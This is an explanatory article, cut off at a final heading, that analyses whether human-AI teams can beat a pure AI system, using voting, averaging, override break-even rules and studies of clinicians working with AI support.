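# Can a human-AI team beat a pure AI system on hard reasoning tasks? The mixing argument and its assumptions

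## What does the mixing argument claim?

The mixing argument is that once an AI strictly outperforms people at a task, any blend of its work with human input scores worse than the AI alone. Here, a human-AI team is any arrangement in which both a person and an AI affect the final answer. For example, a doctor might see a model's diagnosis before she settles on her own, or a forecaster might adjust a model's probability. A pure AI system produces the final answer with no human input after someone has set the task.

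In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Jakob Nielsen (2025) distinguishes agency (deciding to start a task) from judgment (choosing methods and assessing quality along the way). He thinks agency keeps its value for now, while judgment is quickly losing its value. The mixing argument concerns only judgment, so a person who sets the task, for example by picking the theorem to prove, isn't mixing anything into the proof.

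Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The AI strictly outperforms people at the task.
2. A team's answers are a mixture of the answers the AI would have given and the answers the person would have given.
3. A mixture of a better source and a worse one scores below the better source.

Therefore every human-AI team scores below the pure AI system.

Suppose an AI alone gets 90 of 100 test questions right and a person alone gets 60. If they divide the questions at random and the person answers ten, the AI gets 81 of its 90 right on average and the person gets 6 of the other ten, for a team score of 87. If the person answers half the questions, the average team score is 75. Each question moved from the AI to the person lowers the average score by 0.3, so the team averages less than 90 whenever the person answers any of the questions.

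The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the person's questions are chosen at random. If the person took over exactly the ten questions that the AI gets wrong, the team would do at least as well as the AI alone, and probably better. So premise 3 needs a condition on how the mixing happens. Premise 1 also needs clarifying, because "strictly outperforms" can mean several things.

The argument seems to have no founding paper. People state it in passing, often about chess. An early explicit version is in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on AI alignment. Harris, the host, joked that human-AI teams might beat the best machines for another fifteen days or so. He expected that after that "humans of any ability will just be adding noise to the system",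 and he extended the prediction to driving cars, flying planes and proving theorems.

Later versions are usually softer. Nielsen writes that a team tends to fall below the AI's solo level once the AI is the better of the two, and he makes an exception for the very best people in a field, who may still add something when the merely competent subtract. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* has the claim with an "often" in it, and Fortune (2025) likewise reported that the AI on its own often produces the best results. "Often" and "must" are different claims. The first is a summary of experiments, and it could be true even if the argument for the second were broken. (It does have support: in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of over 100 experiments, the average team scored below the better of its two members.)

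Forecasters care about the "must" version because it would let them predict one date instead of two. If it holds, the day an AI strictly outperforms people at research mathematics is also the day mathematicians can no longer improve its answers. If it fails, the two dates can differ, and forecasters also need to estimate the length of the centaur period between them, when teams beat both people alone and AI alone.

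### Beating the doctor is not beating the AI

A finding that AI support made doctors more accurate is usually not evidence for or against the mixing argument, because it compares the team with doctors working alone rather than with the AI working alone.

Augmentation means the team scores higher than the person alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. Complementarity, sometimes called "synergy", means the team scores higher than either alone. In the usual formal definition, given in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022), the combined system must have strictly lower expected loss (average error) than both the human and the algorithm.

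A human-AI team can outperform unaided humans and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed data from 21 medical professionals at the University Hospital of Siena who classified heartbeat patterns on electrocardiograms. Each participant answered alone, then saw the output of a simulated AI and gave a final answer. Participants were right 59% of the time unaided and 66% with AI support, which is a case of augmentation, but the AI alone was right 70% of the time. A hospital could truthfully report the seven-point gain even though the assisted participants were about four points less accurate than the AI alone.

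In four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the team performed better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This pattern follows from the mixing argument, since a mixture of scores of 90 and 60 falls between them. Donahue and colleagues point out that augmentation is still worth having where the realistic alternative is a doctor with no AI. But only complementarity is relevant to whether a team can beat a pure AI system.

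### Three meanings of "strictly outperforms"

In its weakest sense the phrase refers to a higher average score. Campagner and colleagues call this Algorithmic Advantage, and it is what a benchmark result normally establishes. The AI with 90 right answers has it over the person with 60. The averages don't reveal which questions each of them misses, though, and the same two scores are compatible with quite different situations:

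| AI's 10 misses that the person gets right | Both right | Only the AI right | Both wrong | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| 6 | 54 | 36 | 4 | 96 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The oracle ceiling is the score of a team that picks the right answer whenever either member has it. The middle row assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, so someone who gets 60% right overall would also get 60% of the AI's misses right. In the top row, the error overlap (the degree to which the two fail on the same items) is complete, so the person gets none of the AI's misses right and the ceiling is the AI's own score.

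*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this as excess joint error, which is positive when two sources fail together more often than independence would predict. In the top row, they fail together on 10 questions where independence predicts 4. This excess of six points is all that the person could have contributed in the middle row. High overlap may well be normal in some fields. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models did not naturally meet the conditions on error correlation that a team needs, across a range of forecasting benchmarks.

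Donahue and colleagues make the same point with an invented clinic, where doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the final grade gives three quarters of the weight to the algorithm for one type and to the doctor for the other. With one distribution of errors the team is off by 0.53 grades, which is worse than the algorithm, and with another it is off by 0.45, which is better than both. The two cases have the same averages and weights, and differ only in how unevenly each party's errors are split between the patient types. In the second case, the algorithm is off by only 0.2 grades on one type and by 0.8 on the other, where the doctors are off by 0.35.

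The doctors in that clinic were better than the algorithm on one type of patient. A stronger sense of "strictly outperforms" rules this out by requiring the AI to score higher on every type of question. The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a version with two types, which Campagner and colleagues call Meehl's Postulate. It requires the algorithm to beat the clinician both at detecting the disease in people who have it and at ruling it out in people who don't.

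Donahue and colleagues prove a result close to what the argument needs. They show that complementarity, where a team outperforms both its members, is impossible when the algorithm's error is at most the human's on every type of case. But their proof assumes that the team's error on each type lies between those of its two members. Suppose a test has 50 algebra questions and 50 geometry questions. The AI gets 46 right in algebra and 44 in geometry, and the person gets 35 and 25. The AI is better at both subjects, but the person may know the answers to two of the four algebra questions the AI missed. A team that used those two answers and otherwise kept the AI's would get 48 in algebra. The assumption rules this out because 48 is higher than either member's score.

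The problem is that a party can be better across a type of case and still be wrong on some items that the other party gets right. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls such a type a "regime" and states that it is a region of cases, not an individual prediction.

That last condition is the strongest sense: whenever the person has the right answer, the AI has it too. It puts the test in the top row of the table, with an oracle ceiling of 90, and it is the only one of the three that leaves the person nothing to correct. It rules out what Meehl called "broken leg" cases, in which human judgment correctly catches an error of the algorithm. (Think of a formula that predicts who will go to the cinema this week, and a friend who knows that one of them has just broken a leg.)

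Real data rarely look like this, even where the AI is much more accurate. In the Siena study, the AI outperformed the doctors on average but was wrong in 252 of 840 recorded decisions. In 83 of those, the doctor's own first answer was right. A team that always chose correctly between the two answers would have reached 80% accuracy, ten percentage points above the AI.

Some of those 83 may be luck. On a yes-or-no question, a person who tosses a coin is right on about half of the AI's misses. The AI doesn't strictly dominate that person item by item, but it's hard to see how a team could use the coin tosses. Item-by-item dominance would secure the conclusion as far as corrections go, but almost no test result can establish it. A higher average score is easy to establish but does very little to support the conclusion. Someone who moves from "the AI has the higher score" to "people can only do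 damage" has usually switched from the average sense to the item-by-item sense.

Even if the AI is better on every item, a team could still beat it, because the team doesn't have to choose between the two original answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a team that exchanges information may settle on a class that neither the human nor the AI first proposed. In a colonoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues include, the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 1,371 cases, and the doctor's final answer was right in 245 of those. In another 173 cases, both were right at first and the doctor's final answer was wrong. Premise 2 describes teams that select or average answers, and it doesn't obviously apply to teams that discuss them.

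### "More thinking cannot hurt"

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, the director of the MIT center behind the review of over 100 experiments said many people would have assumed the opposite, that the combination of humans and AI would be quite a bit better than its parts.

The mixing argument gives a respectable reason to assume that a human-AI team's best policy scores at least as well as the AI alone. The team can always ignore the person's advice and submit the AI's answer, which scores exactly what the AI scores. A person only adds to the policies the team can choose from, so the best one can't be worse than that.

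This is correct about the best available policy, but the mixing argument is about the policies that teams actually follow, which may not be the best ones. Gavenčiak makes a similar point in an Alignment Forum comment on a post about "cyborg periods", another name for centaur periods (*All of Tomáš Gavenčiak's Comments + Replies*). He grants that in principle an extra thinker should not make a system strictly worse, but thinks this holds only in a very idealized case. If the person's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, the remaining 0.1% is valuable only when someone can reliably tell which cases those are.

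A made-up example shows how demanding "reliably" is. Suppose a person has a better answer than the AI on 10 out of 10,000 questions and a worse answer on the other 9,990. She flags each question where she believes the AI has made a mistake. Even if she catches all 10 real mistakes and wrongly flags only 1% of the other questions, she raises about 100 false flags. A team that uses her answer whenever she raises a flag improves 10 answers and worsens about 100. The team would do better to ignore her, but then it is effectively a pure AI system and can only tie with the AI.

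Knowing when to intervene is therefore a separate skill from knowing the answer. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Cachon calls it a "third skill", beyond reviewing AI output and fixing it. His example is a radiologist who has learned which pathologies the AI reads poorly and intervenes only on those.

A fixed formula can't fully replace that skill. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg study yes-or-no questions on which each party states a probability. They assume both parties are calibrated, meaning that when a party gives "yes" an 80% chance, the answer is yes 80% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. "Just ignore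 the advice when it's bad" isn't such a rule, because it requires a way to recognise bad advice that the two probabilities alone don't provide. The theorem doesn't cover a person who knows something more about the case, like the friend who has heard about the broken leg.

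## When does blending human and AI answers have to score worse?

Whether the mixing argument's conclusion follows depends on how a team turns several answers into one, which is not part of the argument. The simplest methods are fixed rules, chosen in advance and applied the same way to every question. Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's always lowers the score. Voting and averaging can lower or raise it, depending on how much weight the person gets and how often the person and the AI make the same errors.

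### Random choice

Suppose the team tosses a biased coin for each question and uses the person's answer with probability p. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. The final answer is right if the coin picks the person and she is right, which has probability ph, or if it picks the AI and the AI is right, which has probability (1 − p)a. So

team score = ph + (1 − p)a = a − p(a − h).

The mixing argument provably holds for this rule. If the AI is more accurate, a − h is positive, so the team scores below the AI for every p above zero. The loss is p(a − h), the person's share of the questions times the gap in accuracy.

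Error overlap doesn't appear in the formula. It doesn't matter whether the person can answer all of the questions the AI misses or none of them, because a coin that assigns her a tenth of all the questions assigns her only a tenth of those misses, along with a tenth of the questions that only the AI gets right. The proof also covers giving her every tenth question, which has the same effect on average as long as the order of the questions is unrelated to who can answer them.

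### Voting

When one person and one AI vote on yes-or-no questions, they tie whenever they disagree. If the team breaks ties with a fair coin, voting is equivalent to picking one of their answers at random with p = 0.5. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, the team's expected accuracy is again 75%.

If a second person who is also right 60% of the time joins the team, and all three make their errors independently, the two people will outvote the AI on about 180 of 1,000 questions. In 36 of those, they are right and the AI is wrong (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 of the total), and in 144 they are wrong and the AI is right (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9). Majority voting gains 36 correct answers and loses 144, so the team scores 79.2%, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

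The result here depends on how accurate the people are, so the mixing argument doesn't settle it. If each person is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, even though the AI, at 90%, is ten points more accurate than either person. The majority only matches the AI if each person is right 75% of the time. The odds that a person is right are then 3 to 1, and two independent people who agree have combined odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, the same as the AI's.

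Multiplying odds also gives the best way to weight the votes. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) examines how a group with a common goal but unequal abilities should decide between two options. The resulting rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the voter's accuracy, and picks the option with the larger total. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The rule assumes that voters err independently, that both options are equally likely beforehand, and that the team knows everyone's accuracy.

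*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof that no rule for combining votes does better than the log-odds rule. For any pattern of votes, either the voters who chose "yes" are all right and the others all wrong, or the reverse. The log-odds rule picks whichever of these is more probable, so no other rule can be right more often. "Always follow the AI" is one of those other rules, so under the three assumptions the log-odds rule does at least as well as the AI.

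In the example, the AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and each person's are 1.5 to 1. Five people who all agree on a different answer can't overturn the AI's, because their combined odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1. Six can, with combined odds of about 11.4 to 1. So with up to five people, the ideal rule always gives the AI's answer and the team ties the AI at 90%.

Adding a sixth person only raises the score from 90% to 90.1%, though. All six people are right and the AI wrong on about 0.47% of questions, and all six are wrong and the AI right on about 0.37%, so overturning the AI in those cases gains about 0.1 percentage points. With equal votes, the same seven voters would score only 79.3%, and an equal vote would need more than thirty people who are each right 60% of the time to beat the AI. Equal voting lowers the score because it gives these people too much weight,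 but someone who has seen only equal votes could easily conclude that including them is harmful.

Small differences in skill can change which decision rule is best. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with three voters whose accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%. The best voter should decide alone, since an equally weighted majority vote would score only 67.3%. If the weakest voter improves to 65%, the majority vote becomes optimal and scores 71.9%.

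Another of their examples is a group of two voters with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. The best member alone scores 90%, an equal vote scores 87.7%, and a weighted vote scores 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong voters decide if they agree, and the other three break the tie if they don't. If the strong voters were two AIs, three much weaker people would add 2.7 points by settling their disagreements. But a third independent AI with 90% accuracy would help more, because a majority vote of three such AIs scores 97.2%. Whether the team wins therefore depends on which pure AI system it is compared with.

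Exam questions usually have more than two options, which helps the people on the team. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining language models' answers, derives the optimal weights for any number of options. If a voter who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, the voter's odds are multiplied by the number of wrong options. With four options, the AI's factor becomes 27 and each person's becomes 4.5. Two people who agree still can't overturn the AI (4.5 × 4.5 is about 20), but three can (about 91), and a team of three people and the AI scores 91.5%. Agreement among three people counts for more here because they are less likely to make the same mistake when there are three wrong answers to choose from. One weaker person can never overturn the AI, however many options there are.

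Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Six colleagues who learned the same misconception from the same textbook provide less evidence than six independent people. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing dependent voters into blocs and giving each bloc a weight based on its joint accuracy. If the six always give the same answer, their bloc is right 60% of the time, so it gets the weight of one person and never overturns the AI.

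Dependence can also help the group. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which, while each of the others is right with some fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, each voter is right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of the three is right 81% of the time. A majority of three independent voters at 60% would be right only 64.8% of the time. The first group does better because its members' errors coincide less often than independent errors would.

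(None of this conflicts with the theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg about fixed rules. It also covers situations where errors are dependent, and the log-odds rule loses its guarantee there.)

### Averaging

When the answers are numbers, the team can choose a value between them. Suppose an AI and a person both forecast tomorrow's temperature, and both are unbiased, so that each one's errors average out to zero. Let s be the AI's error size (the square root of its average squared error), t the person's error size, and r the correlation between their errors. If the person gets weight w and the AI gets 1 − w, the team's error is the same weighted average of their two errors. Squaring this and taking the average gives

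average squared error = (1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst.

At w = 0 this is s², the AI's own squared error. For a very small w, the w² terms hardly matter, and the squared error changes by about −2ws(s − rt). This is a reduction exactly when r is below s/t. So some human weight helps if and only if the error correlation is below the AI's error size divided by the person's. The squared error is an upward-curving parabola in w, so if a small weight doesn't help, a larger one won't either. The lowest point is at

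w = (s² − rst)/(s² + t² − 2rst).

This result goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (John Bates and Clive Granger, 1969, reprinted 2010), which combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the combination could have a lower squared error than either set.

Suppose the AI's error size is 1 degree and the person's is 2 degrees. The AI alone then has a squared error of 1, and the person alone has a squared error of 4. The correlation threshold is 0.5.

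| Error correlation | Best human weight | Squared error at that weight | Squared error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.85 |

If their errors are uncorrelated, a person who is twice as far off as the AI can still cut the AI's squared error by a fifth, provided her answer gets a weight of 0.2. Any weight between 0 and 0.4 improves on the AI alone, because squared error plotted against the weight is a parabola, which returns to its starting height at twice the distance of its lowest point. Giving her half the weight therefore makes the team worse than the AI. At a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives her a slightly negative weight, about −0.08, which means moving the forecast away from hers. If the team allows only weights between 0 and 1, its best choice is to give her a weight of 0.

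Unlike random choice, averaging lets errors cancel. If the AI is one degree too high and the person two degrees too low, a forecast between theirs can be closer to the truth than either. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, give an exact formula for the benefit. They were combining neural networks, but their equation applies to any set of numerical predictions:

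team's squared error = weighted average of the members' squared errors − disagreement.

Disagreement here is the weighted average of the squared distances between the members' predictions and the team's prediction. In the uncorrelated case with a human weight of 0.2, the members' squared errors average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Subtracting the disagreement of 0.8 gives the team an average squared error of 0.8. If the team instead picked one of the two forecasts at random, using the person's 20% of the time, its average squared error would be 1.6. The mixing argument correctly includes the members' average error but omits the disagreement term.

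The equation guarantees that the team does at least as well as its average member, but not necessarily as well as its best one. At equal weights, the members' squared errors average 2.5 and the team's is 1.25, so the team beats the average but still loses to the AI. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

One way to reach that point is for the person's forecast to be the AI's forecast plus independent random error. The correlation is then exactly s/t, however large the added error, and her best weight is zero. Harris's prediction that people would just be adding noise is correct for such a person. But being less accurate than the AI doesn't mean that a person is only adding noise, because someone who relies on different evidence can have the same error size with a much lower correlation.

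Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, discusses forecasters who share some public information and also have private information. For example, suppose four independent readings of a quantity each have a squared error of 1. The AI averages three of them, for a squared error of 0.33, and the person averages two, for 0.5. If the AI has both of her readings, the best weight on her answer is zero. If it has only one of them, the best weight is a third, and the team's squared error falls to 0.28. Pooling all four readings would reduce it to 0.25. Wallis explains that averaging forecasts uses information less efficiently than pooling it, because both forecasts already contain the public information and the average gives it too much weight.

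### Bias and badly estimated weights

The threshold and the requirement that the weights add up to one both assume unbiased forecasts. Granger (2001) explains the requirement as a way of keeping the combination unbiased. If the human or the AI tends to be too high or too low, a more general condition applies: some human weight helps when the average product of the two errors is below the AI's average squared error. Opposite biases make that product smaller, so a person who is usually too low can improve the forecasts of an AI that is usually too high, even if she knows nothing about the individual cases.

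An example from Bates and Granger's paper shows how much blending can reduce error. Clements (2017) retells it, with a later re-analysis, in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. Two simple models forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965, one assuming linear growth and the other exponential growth. The exponential model's squared errors summed to 84.4, against 263.3 for the linear model. Still, blending the two forecasts with a weight of 0.16 on the linear model reduced the sum to 78.8.

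The exponential model had forecast too high on average and the straight line too low. When the re-analysis corrected each forecast by that model's average past error, the exponential model on its own came down to 77.0, and no positive weight on the straight line improved it further. The best weight was −0.22. The general condition fits both results. Multiplying the two models' errors year by year and adding up gives about 47 before the correction, which is below 84.4, and about 97 after it, which is above 77.0. (Both weights come from hindsight, since they use the errors of the whole period.)

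The same could easily happen with a person in place of the weaker model. A trial might find that averaging a doctor's estimates with the AI's beats the AI alone, even if the doctor's estimates only help by cancelling a constant bias in the AI's. A pure AI system with a bias correction would get the same benefit, and possibly more, without the doctor. So I'd count such a trial as only weak evidence that the doctor knows something the AI doesn't.

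Teams also have to estimate their weights, usually from a short track record. About one person in six whose true accuracy is 60% will get at least eight out of ten test questions right. A team that recruited two such people would put each one's odds of being right at 4 to 1 or better. When the two agreed, their combined odds of at least 16 to 1 would outweigh the AI's 9 to 1, and the team would again score 79.2%. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when the accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. They also analyse a cruder weight for short track records, the observed accuracy minus one half, and note that it can't exploit a single highly competent expert as the log-odds rule does. Even if the accuracies were measured perfectly, the AI would get a weight of 0.4 and each person 0.1, so five people who agreed could overturn the AI. A team with five people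 would then score 89.9%, just below the AI alone.

When averaging, a team can easily get the correlation wrong. In the temperature example, a team that assumes uncorrelated errors will give the person a weight of 0.2. If the true correlation is 0.25, the squared error is 0.96 and the team still beats the AI. If it is 0.6, the squared error is 1.18 and including the person's forecast makes the result worse.

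Forecasters often avoid the problem by giving every forecast equal weight. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple combinations that ignore correlations often beat attempts to estimate the optimal weights. But equal weighting treats the forecasts as interchangeable, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe, and Wallis recommends it for the common case where competing forecasts have similar error variances. A person and a much better AI don't have similar error variances. If their errors are uncorrelated, an equal average beats the AI only when the person's error size is less than about 1.73 times the AI's, and any positive correlation lowers that limit.

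## What must a person know for a team to beat a stronger AI?

Random choice, voting and averaging treat every question alike. A person working with an AI can instead keep most of its answers and substitute her own only where she thinks the AI is wrong. Whether the team then beats the AI depends on how many of the AI's errors she could correct and how well she can tell those errors from its correct answers.

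### The break-even rule

Suppose again that the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right and the person gets 60. A two-by-two table shows who is right on which questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 34 | 6 |

The person's choices matter on only 38 of these questions, the 34 that only the AI gets right and the 4 that only she gets right. The oracle ceiling is 56 + 34 + 4 = 94. Compared with the AI alone, she can raise the score by at most 4 points or lower it by up to 34.

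Let x be the share of those 4 questions on which she overrides the AI, and y the share of the 34. Then

team score = 90 + 4x − 34y.

This is above 90 exactly when x/y is greater than 34/4 = 8.5. In other words, she has to override the AI's errors at more than 8.5 times the rate at which she overrides its correct answers. Even if she catches all four errors, she can afford only three mistaken overrides. (Overrides on the six questions that both get wrong don't affect the score.)

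A better AI is harder for the team to beat. Suppose the AI gets 98 out of 100 questions right and the person still gets 60, with both right on 59, only the AI right on 39, only the person right on 1, and both wrong on 1. The oracle ceiling is now 99 and the break-even ratio is 39. If she corrects the one AI error she can, replacing a single correct AI answer with a wrong one cancels the gain.

The ratio is at least the person's error rate divided by the AI's, which is 4 for the first AI and 20 for the better one. It equals that minimum only if the person knows the answer to every question the AI misses. If the person's error rate stays the same, this minimum doubles each time the AI's error rate halves.

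Campagner and colleagues state the break-even rule in a form that is easier to check. Their condition, which they call Human Correction, applies to yes-or-no questions and requires the AI to be wrong in more than half of the cases where the final answer follows the person against the AI. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for complementarity if the AI is more accurate than the person and the team never changes an answer on which both agree. In the Siena study of electrocardiograms, only the AI was right in 173 cases and only the doctor was right in 83, so the doctors needed a ratio of about 2.1 to break even, but they reached only about 1.45.

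Their most general condition also covers teams that change an answer the person and the AI agreed on. In a study of spinal X-rays with 288 recorded decisions, the doctors' overrides fixed 45 of the AI's errors and made 9 of its correct answers wrong. The doctors also changed 16 answers that both had right and 10 that both had wrong. The net gain over the AI was 45 − 9 − 16 + 10 = 30 decisions, or about ten percentage points, although doctors and AI were about equally accurate alone. The condition is only arithmetic, since it follows from subtracting the AI's score from the team's. It's useful for deciding what to count, but it doesn't explain how a person could know which answers to change.

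### Private information and different skills

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons why a weaker person would be right on some questions that a stronger AI misses. People may have different information from the AI, or they may process the same information differently. A doctor who has talked to the patient has private information, meaning information that the AI lacks. Someone who recognises a cat in a blurred photograph that the AI misclassifies has the same information but a different skill.

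A person who knows something the AI doesn't can improve its predictions, even if she uses that knowledge badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example where the outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The AI sees only X and uses it precisely. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and she adds some noise of her own. The AI can easily be much more accurate, but her prediction still contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X. Another expert might be just as inaccurate but ignore U, and he would add nothing, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which expert would help.

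*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it reduces expected loss when someone uses it optimally. The marginal value of the person's knowledge is then the value of her signal and the AI's together, minus the value of the AI's alone. This marginal value is never negative, and it is zero if the AI already has everything she knows. The paper defines marginal value for an AI that advises a person, but the definition works in both directions.

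In the model, the person and the AI each estimate a number by averaging independent, equally informative clues. Suppose the AI averages 60 clues and the person 20. The table gives the team's accuracy as the number of clues a single estimate would need to average to be as accurate. The AI alone is at 60.

| Her clues that the AI also has | Ideal combination | Treating the estimates as independent |
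|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 of 20 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| 15 of 20 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
| 20 of 20 | 60 | 53.3 |

The last column shows what Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. The team treats the two estimates as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice. It does worse than the AI once the AI has more than 13 of the person's 20 clues. Everything she contributes is true and relevant, but the team still loses because it gives her contribution too much weight.

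The model assumes that both parties use their clues perfectly. If the AI misreads some of its clues, a person with the same information but different skills could still help the team beat it.

An ideal combiner can sometimes exceed the oracle ceiling. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, making their errors independently. Amin and colleagues calculate that one flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two raise it to 83%. Working alone, each would be most accurate by answering "no" for every patient. Their answers would be identical, so the two-by-two table would give the doctor nothing to correct. But a team that answers "yes" when both raise a flag makes about 610 errors per million patients instead of 1,000. (The doctor here is as good as the AI, but the same thing happens with a slightly worse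 one.)

This works only if the two share their flags and not just their final answers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves that a rule which picks one member's answer can never exceed the ceiling. When the answers are probabilities on yes-or-no questions, the proof extends to any compromise between the two probabilities, under the usual ways of scoring them. The proof doesn't cover the combined 83%, because each member's own answer is 6.5% and any compromise between them would also be 6.5%.

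### Testing whether experts know something extra

Alur and colleagues also devised a test for private information. They find pairs of cases with identical recorded data, randomly choose whether to swap the expert's two predictions in each pair, and recompute her total error, repeating this many times. If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded data, the swaps should make no systematic difference. If her real predictions have a lower total error than nearly all the shuffled sets, she must be using information outside that data.

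Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They counted each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent intervention, die within 30 days, or return after being discharged. By that standard, the physicians were right 55% of the time. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula with nine inputs, and a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time.

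Yet the physicians passed the test easily. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. The physicians evidently knew something that the nine inputs didn't contain. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

The 55% probably makes the physicians look worse than they were. They admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, compared with 73% for the rule, and most hospitals would rather admit too many people than miss a severe bleed. Alur and colleagues describe the test as checking a necessary condition for complementarity. It can show that experts have something to add, but a team would still have to find a way to use it. A nine-input formula is also a weak benchmark, and an AI with access to the physician's notes might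 already have most of the extra information.

The test can also cover differences in skill if the researchers match cases by an AI's prediction instead of by the raw data. It then detects anything the expert adds to that AI, whether from private information or from a better reading of the same data.

### Why confidence isn't enough

Suppose the person knows four answers that the AI doesn't. She still has to recognise those questions, and the natural way is to override the AI when she is sure and it isn't. But Peng and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

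A small test, adapted from the construction in their proof, shows how this happens:

| Questions | Right answer | AI's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | no | 67% | 0% |
| 12 | no | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | yes | 25% | 67% |
| 1 | no | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | no | 25% | 0% |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the AI gives "yes" a probability of 67% on six questions, and "yes" is correct on four of them. If each party answers "yes" whenever its probability is above 50%, the AI gets 23 of the 27 questions right and the person gets 22. A team that averages the two probabilities gets 21, and so does a team that follows whoever is more confident. Both teams answer "no" whenever one party gives 67% and the other 25%, but the answer to all six of those questions is "yes".

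A team that knew this would answer "yes" to those six and score 27. But the same construction produces another test on which both parties are calibrated and the right answer is always "no" when they give 67% and 25%. The team can't tell from the probabilities alone which test it is taking. The proof generalises this. For any rule that sometimes goes against each party, Peng and colleagues build questions on which it does so when that party is right, then add other questions to keep everyone calibrated.

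The theorem has an exception for certainty. A calibrated party who gives exactly 0% or 100% is never wrong, so a team can safely follow the AI except where the person is certain. On the test above, the person overrules the AI on the two questions where the AI gives 67% and the person gives 0%, and the team scores 25. Peng and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which one party only overrides "obvious" errors. They compare it to the use of algorithms in sport to make tennis line calls or offside decisions when the algorithm is certain.

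High confidence doesn't carry the same guarantee as certainty. Suppose a person is 95% sure of her answer on each of 100 questions and is right on 95. If the AI agrees with her on those 95 and disagrees on the other five, she is wrong every time she overrides it. Her confidence is calibrated over all 100 questions but not over the five where they disagree, which are the only ones where overriding the AI changes the answer. This makes the exception narrower than it sounds, since people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong.

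Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make successful collaboration possible. One is independence. If the two parties err independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the person should override whenever her odds of being right are higher than the AI's. At 95% her odds are 19 to 1, which beats an AI at 9 to 1. The other is a joint track record, which shows who tends to be right when the two disagree. (The theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two options. It also depends on counting right answers: if the score is squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.)

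### Learning where the person is better

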